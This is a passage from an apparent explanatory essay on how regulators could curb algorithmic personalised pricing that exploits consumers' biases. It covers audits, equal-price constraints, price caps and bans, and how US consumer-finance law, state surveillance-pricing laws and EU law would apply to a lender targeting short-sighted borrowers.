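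Huang and Hooker's protocol solves this problem by allowing three verdicts. Suppose the regulator tolerates a price gap of up to $5. A measured gap of $12, give or take $3, fails because it is at least $9. A gap of $2, give or take $2, passes because it is at most $4. A gap of $2, give or take $6, could be as large as $8, so the verdict is "insufficient information" and the seller has to provide more data. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, which seems fair if the seller wants legal protection in return.

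### Writing equal prices into the code

As well as testing algorithms, regulators could require sellers to build a constraint into them. Bar-Gill and colleagues suggest limiting how much outcomes differ between imperfectly informed or imperfectly rational consumers and well-informed, rational ones. In the audit example, the algorithm could still charge people with high incomes $20 more, but it would have to close or narrow the $12 gap between biased and unbiased buyers.

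A seller required to treat less informed buyers equally might comply by raising the price for unbiased buyers. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, work out how a monopolist would set prices if it had to offer two groups, such as men and women, the same range of prices whenever they cost the same to serve. They show that the seller's problem amounts to pairing buyers from the two groups and setting one price for each pair.

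Suppose the groups are of equal size and each buyer costs $40 to serve. If one member of a pair would pay $100 and the other $112, the seller earns $120 by charging $100 and selling to both, but only $72 by charging $112 and selling to one. If the two would pay $100 and $300, it earns more by charging $300 and selling only to the second. The most profitable plan pairs middling buyers with each other and charges the lower of their two values. It pairs the buyers who would pay the most with people from the other group who would pay little, and charges the higher value. The highest-value buyers gain nothing, some low-value buyers are priced out, and only those in the middle benefit. The group the law was meant to protect may gain less than the other group.

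The results would need some reinterpretation before they applied to bias. Strack and Yang measure buyers' gains by willingness to pay, which in Bar-Gill's markets includes mistakes. Someone who would pay $112 for a product worth $90 to them seems to gain $12 by buying it at a reduced price of $100, but actually loses $10. An equal price, like competition, can therefore reduce the money buyers lose through a mistake without preventing the mistake. A buyer who overrates a product may also be better off if the constraint raises its price above what they would pay.

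The authors also study a stricter rule, which requires the two groups to buy equally often and to pay the same range of prices when they do. It helps the group willing to pay more and hurts the other. If biased buyers mostly overrate the product, they are the group willing to pay more, so a regulator who wanted to protect them might prefer this rule even though it hurts unbiased buyers.

Under either version, the seller's software needs some measure of which customers are biased so that it can charge them the same prices as unbiased customers. The seller could use that measure to exploit the biased customers elsewhere. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the survey answers itself and telling the seller only whether its prices comply.

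### Who would do the testing

A seller may retrain its algorithm the day after an audit. According to CEME's review, Bar-Gill and Sunstein's book therefore proposes that regulators develop "policing algorithms" to monitor sellers' pricing algorithms. Such a program might send thousands of imaginary customers to a seller's pricing system each day, changing one characteristic at a time, and alert staff when prices began to vary with a characteristic that suggests consumer bias.

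The book argues that auditing algorithms is more manageable than it sounds, because a handful of large technology firms and a small number of developers supply most of the algorithms in commercial use. That helps, but two shops that train the same software on different customers may set different prices, so regulators would have to test more than the developer's version. Regulators would also face the usual risks of relying on software themselves. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, weigh the benefits and harms of this kind of regulation, and think AI is now so common in large organisations that regulators or the firms they oversee are almost certain to use it.

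Sellers would adapt to monitoring too. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that an algorithm can pass a related kind of audit, one for collusion between sellers, by behaving as though the seller's costs were higher than they are.

Akinbusoye, who wrote the CEME review, doubts that regulators have the skill, political will or independence for the job. He points out that large technology firms help fund election campaigns and have close relationships with elected officials. Bar-Gill and Sunstein discuss the feasibility of their proposals in their 2026 reply to critics.

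Some evidence suggests that regulators can at least get the information. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered several firms to explain how they use personal data in pricing, and its staff published early findings in January 2025. The staff found that retailers can tailor prices using details as small as mouse movements or the products someone leaves in an online shopping cart, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*. But the published summaries were heavily redacted, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

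Self-testing would ease regulators' shortage of skill, since sellers would do most of the work and regulators would only check it. It would do less to secure their independence, because a regulator that did not want to find a problem could set a generous tolerance or accept too many controls. Publishing those choices along with the results would let researchers and journalists challenge them, as they did with Instacart's prices.

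## Bans, price caps and liability under US and EU consumer law

Disclosure and audits give people better information, and an equal-price constraint narrows the price gap between buyers, but a seller can still charge someone more than a product is worth to them. Bar-Gill and his co-authors have also considered limiting sellers more directly, through a ban on all price discrimination, limits on sellers' data, a price cap for each buyer, and a ban on exploiting buyers' mistakes.

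### Banning price discrimination or cutting off its data

In his 2019 essay, Bar-Gill called a ban on all price discrimination "too blunt". It would stop sellers from charging people more for their mistakes, but also from cutting prices for people who would not otherwise buy. It could also keep some services off the market. Bar-Gill gives the example of a doctor who will move to a small town only if she can charge some patients more than others. In the earlier market of 100 accurate buyers, a seller would earn $900 before start-up costs with a single price and $1,800 with personalised prices. If its start-up costs were $1,200, it would enter the market only if it could personalise prices.

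This defence is weaker when buyers overrate the product. Bar-Gill points out that buyers who judge a product's value accurately gain from the extra choice as long as price discrimination is imperfect and leaves them some surplus. Buyers who overestimate the product will probably pay more than it is worth to them even then.

Privacy rules could instead deny sellers the data they use to estimate willingness to pay. Bar-Gill sees his theory as a new argument for such rules, but he is not sure that buyers would gain overall, because sellers also use the data to match people with suitable products, and lenders use it to judge risk. Suppose one borrower will cost a lender $50 on average and another $150. A lender that cannot tell them apart has to charge both about $100, so the safer borrower subsidises the riskier one.

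Data limits can be partial. Porat (2026), in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms*, finds that rights to erase data or opt out of its collection could raise total welfare where sellers use purchase history to set prices, even though sellers would know less. Buyers could keep sharing the data that helps them, but they would need to know which data that is.

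### A price cap for each buyer

Suppose a product is worth $1,000 to a buyer who thinks it is worth $1,500. A seller with good data will charge her just under $1,500, and she will lose almost $500. If the law caps her price at $1,000, she breaks even. If the product costs $1,200 to make, the seller won't sell at that price, which is the right result because the product is worth less to her than it costs to make.

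Bar-Gill credits the idea of personalised price caps to Ziv Ben-Shahar, who proposed them in a 2017 thesis at Macalester College to address unfair pricing among buyers who make no mistakes. Bar-Gill's version sets the cap at the buyer's preference-based willingness to pay, meaning what they would pay if they judged the product correctly. A single cap for the whole market would work less well because a cap of $1,000, for example, would not help someone who pays $900 for a product worth $600 to them.

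The table applies these limits to the earlier market, in which 100 buyers have true values from $0 to $100 and each unit costs $40 to make. It assumes that enforcement is perfect and that a seller without data charges everyone the same price.

| Limit on the seller | Consumer surplus, accurate buyers | Total welfare, accurate buyers | Consumer surplus, $30 overestimate | Total welfare, $30 overestimate |
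| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $1,800 | −$2,700 | $1,350 |
| Ban on all price discrimination, or no data | $450 | $1,350 | −$337.50 | $1,687.50 |
| Personalised cap, or ban on exploiting mistakes | $0 | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 |

The blunt ban does better here than Bar-Gill's dismissal suggests. When buyers overestimate the product by $30, it removes most of their loss and raises total welfare, and the regulator doesn't need to know anything about individual buyers. A perfect cap does better still, but the ban is better for buyers once caps exceed their true values by more than about $5. If every cap were $10 too high, buyers would lose $700 in total, about twice their loss under the ban. Caps $10 too low would give buyers a gain of $500, although the seller would refuse some worthwhile sales, so a regulator who cared mainly about buyers should aim low.

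To set the caps, the regulator would have to separate each buyer's preferences from their mistakes, for each product, and revise the figures as people's circumstances changed. Bar-Gill thinks this obstacle is "perhaps" surmountable in a world of big data. Setting caps would be much harder than conducting an audit, which needs to measure bias only in a sample of customers, and the regulator would have to keep a detailed file on everyone. Grochowski (2026), in *Algorithmic Price Fairness*, considers price caps ill-suited to personalised pricing and would rather give buyers a reference price, such as the price without personalisation. With a reference price, the buyer in the example could see whether she was paying more than usual, but not that the product was worth only $1,000 to her.

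### Banning only the exploitation of mistakes

A ban on exploiting misperceptions requires less information than a price cap, because the regulator has to show that a mistake raised the price but doesn't have to determine what the product is actually worth to each buyer. If a lender's code contains a rule for identifying short-sighted borrowers, that rule is strong evidence of exploitation.

There is also an economic case for such a ban even when firms compete. Bar-Gill cites Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi's *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (2017), which showed that identifying naive customers can make competing firms more willing to add wasteful features to their offers to exploit those customers.

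The 2023 article reserves outright bans for obvious or egregious cases. Bans are hard to use more widely because the same offer can exploit one person and suit another. Three months without charges may trap a short-sighted borrower but help someone who will start a new job before the charges begin. If blocking an exploitative offer saves a borrower $30 and blocking a useful one costs a borrower $60, a ban helps borrowers overall only when more than two-thirds of the offers it blocks are exploitative. A regulator can be that confident about a rule written to find short-sighted people, but seldom about a black-box algorithm it has not audited.

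Insurance regulators have already tried something similar. Bar-Gill's essay mentions criticism of the insurer Allstate for basing prices partly on how likely customers were to compare rivals' offers. Maryland told insurers to stop this kind of "price optimization" in 2014, and California did the same in 2015. The regulators objected to the practice without needing proof that any particular customer had made a mistake.

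### The short-sighted borrower under the FTC Act

Regulators may not need a new ban. Bar-Gill told Harvard Magazine that existing prohibitions on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices may extend to companies that charge less sophisticated customers more. The lender described earlier is a useful test of this idea, since its software offers short-sighted borrowers a $270 loan instead of the ordinary $240 one.

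Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC can apply this test to lenders other than banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has a nearly identical test that covers large banks too.

The injury is probably substantial. An extra $30 is not much for one borrower, but the FTC has long treated small harms to many people as substantial, and 100,000 such borrowers would lose $3 million a year. The regulator would need to justify using the ordinary loan as the baseline, since a lender is generally free to charge $270.

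Whether borrowers could reasonably avoid the injury is a harder question. Courts ask whether consumers had reason to anticipate the harm and the means to avoid it. If the lender showed both loans, it would argue that the borrower could have chosen the cheaper one, especially as federal law already requires lenders to state the total finance charge. The regulator could reply that the lender took advantage of an obstacle to free choice, which is a reason to intervene under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness. But the statement is mostly concerned with obstacles such as withheld information and coercion. The regulator's case would be much stronger if the lender showed short-sighted borrowers only the $270 loan, because they would not know that a cheaper one existed.

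The lender could then point to countervailing benefits. Some borrowers need three months without charges, and the extra revenue might pay for cheaper loans to other people. A regulator could answer the first point with audit results showing that short-sighted borrowers got the expensive offer even when they had enough cash. The second point requires evidence about the lender's costs and competitors, and the gain to one group of borrowers would have to outweigh the other group's $3 million loss.

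### Why the "abusive" standard fits better

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also lets the CFPB act against abusive practices in consumer finance. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term of the product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of the fact that the consumer does not understand material risks or costs, cannot protect their own interests, or reasonably relies on the firm.

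This standard seems to fit algorithmic harm more easily than the unfairness standard does. It depends on whether the firm took advantage of the consumer's weakness, which is close to how Bar-Gill and colleagues define the problem, and it does not require proof of substantial injury or weighing the harm against benefits to other people. But how well it fits depends on the kind of mistake. A cardholder who wrongly expects never to pay late misunderstands what the card will cost her. A short-sighted borrower may know exactly what she will pay in month six but give it too little weight, so the regulator would probably have to argue that she could not protect her own interests. It would also have to show that the lender's advantage was "unreasonable", which the Act does not define.

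The standard covers only financial products, so it does not protect people who buy gym memberships or baldness cures. New York went further in December 2025 with a law that lets its attorney general pursue unfair and abusive practices by businesses generally.

Federal enforcement looks less likely than it did when the 2023 article appeared. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its 2023 policy statement on abusive practices and dozens of other guidance documents, and the Trump administration has tried to cut most of the agency's staff. State attorneys general can enforce the federal standard against many lenders.

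Bar-Gill has also suggested borrowing disparate impact from discrimination law. He told Harvard Magazine that if less sophisticated customers paid more, that result alone should trigger legal scrutiny, whatever data the algorithm used. But short-sighted people are not a protected group under existing discrimination law, and the CFPB proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its fair-lending rules.

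### Does the lender have to know?

Bar-Gill and colleagues argue that transparency can help overcome "mens rea-type" hurdles, meaning requirements that a defendant knew or intended what it was doing. A lender with a black-box algorithm might say it never knew that its software charged short-sighted borrowers more. It would struggle to plead ignorance if an audit had found a $12 gap between biased and unbiased borrowers.

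Neither unfairness nor abusiveness has knowledge or intent as an element. A lender can break the FTC Act without knowing what its software does, and the FTC can order the lender to stop. Audits therefore matter less for establishing these violations than readers might infer from Bar-Gill's argument.

A lender's knowledge affects how much it has to pay. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the FTC has relied mainly on another part of the FTC Act to recover consumers' money. If the lender has broken no specific FTC rule, that part requires proof that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. The CFPB's penalties also rise with knowledge. Before adjustment for inflation, the maximum is $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation and $1 million a day for a knowing one. Lenders therefore have a reason not to test their own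 algorithms, so tying what they pay to what they know works best if audits are compulsory.

Bar-Gill and colleagues leave the choice among legal doctrines to later work. Haggai Porat surveys more of the options in a handbook chapter on US law, subtitled "A Legal Void". According to the abstract posted by Public Citizen, Porat calls the United States the "Wild West" of algorithmic personalised pricing, less regulated than the EU or China. He also argues that many rules written for other purposes, in antitrust, consumer contracts and data protection, are "often well-suited" to the problem. The subtitle therefore overstates the gap, because courts might apply many existing laws to personalised pricing even though few address it specifically. Porat takes no position on how much regulation there should be.

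### The bans that US legislators have chosen

States and cities have begun to ban "surveillance pricing", which generally means using personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. Maryland's law took effect on October 1, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Maryland Targets Surveillance Pricing* (2026), it covers delivery services and food shops of at least 15,000 square feet, and exempts financial institutions from some provisions. It would therefore do little about the lender. Consumer Reports criticised the law for loopholes and weak enforcement.

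Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle have also passed bans, according to Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation*. New York's City Council voted 44 to 5 for a broader ban on November 12, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Smalley (2026) reported the next day, in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, that a similar state bill had passed in June but was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Other bills go further, including one in California that would cover all retailers, with penalties of up to $12,500 per violation and three times as much for intentional ones, according to DLA Piper (2026).

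These laws depend on whether personal data affected the price, not on whether the buyer made a mistake. They therefore restrict some pricing that Bar-Gill would leave alone, such as charging richer people more. They also don't cover exploitation that needs no personal data. For example, the lender could attract short-sighted borrowers without identifying them by offering everyone three free months.

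Exemptions for discounts create another gap. State bills typically allow loyalty programmes and widely available discounts, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*. Consumer Reports objected that New York City's bill lets sellers use purchase history to give shoppers different discounts. A seller that wanted $100 from careful shoppers and $112 from biased ones could set a list price of $112 and send the careful shoppers a $12 coupon. The city would have to show that the coupon was not one of the "legitimate and transparent" discounts the bill allows.

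Most of the examples used to justify the laws involve buyers in need. The City Council cited a whistleblower's account of a ride-hailing app that charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Consumer Reports described a tired parent who buys baby products at night and has no time to compare prices. Like the stranded traveller in the earlier example, these buyers may not be making a mistake. Voters who support the bans may think it wrong to profit from someone's desperation, which is a broader objection than Bar-Gill's.

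There is still little evidence about how often companies do any of this. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. In these orders, the FTC does not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### The same lender in the EU

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It took effect in February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

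Ordinary short-sightedness is not on that list. The ban might cover a lender whose software targeted people already in serious debt, since debt is part of their economic situation, but it would be less likely to cover one that targeted well-paid people who are short-sighted. An extra charge equivalent to $30 also may not count as significant harm.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is broader, with a general test that prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. EU courts assume this consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, which makes it hard to challenge a practice that only biased people fall for. The directive gives extra protection to groups vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity". Credulity comes closest to what Bar-Gill means, but a person can be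 short-sighted about money without being gullible.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2024 case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered insurance alongside its personal loans. The court held that biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions. It also held that offering the two products together was not unfair in itself, so a regulator must still prove that the particular practice distorted people's choices.

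Another part of the directive makes the seller's knowledge relevant. In deciding whether a seller has used undue influence, a court considers whether the seller exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, "of which the trader is aware". An audit could make the seller aware of such a circumstance. But the provision seems better suited to the stranded traveller than to the optimistic gym member, who has suffered no misfortune that the gym could exploit.

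The European Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. Its 2025 consultation asked about personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The Act would best serve Bar-Gill's purposes by naming behavioural biases as a vulnerability, so that regulators would not have to interpret "credulity" broadly to cover them.

### What a ban would cost, and who would pay

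The most familiar objection to banning personalised prices is that poorer buyers would pay more. Omri Ben-Shahar writes in his Jotwell review that outright bans "may not be smart" and that empirical studies have repeatedly found that personalised prices benefit people on low incomes. Bar-Gill partly agrees and accepts that such buyers can gain even when they slightly overestimate a product's value.

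Suppose a product would bring a buyer $100 of benefit, but he is willing to pay only $60 because money is tight, and optimism raises that to $75. At a personalised price of $75, he gains $25. If a ban on personalised pricing leads the seller to charge everyone $85, he does not buy the product and gains nothing. A personalised cap would set his price at $60 and let him gain $40. This is the strongest argument for the cap over the ban, if regulators could make it work. However, evidence that poorer people pay less does not show that they get good value, since a product such as a baldness cure can be cheap and useless.

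Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a legal scholar at UCLA, has the opposite worry, that a narrow ban would leave the main problem in place. In the workshop draft *Against Data Driven Price Discrimination* (2026), Afrouzi argues that if sellers set prices from people's online activity, anything a person does online might cost them money later. Someone who looks up a country on a map has to wonder whether sellers will take them for a tourist or a business traveller. People may then search, read and speak less freely. A student discount does not have this effect, because everyone knows what triggers it.

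The objection that people may censor themselves to avoid higher prices applies even if every buyer judges products perfectly and every poor buyer pays less. It supports limits on data more than a ban on exploiting mistakes. Bar-Gill doubts such limits, but he and his co-authors accept the ban in clear cases. The objection also raises a problem for notices like New York's, which may make shoppers more anxious because they leave out which data were used to set the price. It would be stronger with evidence of self-censorship. Porat's experiment showed that some buyers hold back purchases to avoid higher prices, but it did not test whether they hold back searches or opinions.

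In their June 2026 reply to critics, Bar-Gill and Sunstein discuss some benefits of personalisation, some costs of forbidding it, and challenges to the feasibility of their preferred approaches. They still regard unsophisticated consumers as especially vulnerable to algorithmic harm. They also consider whether, and in what sense, algorithms might have an unconscious.
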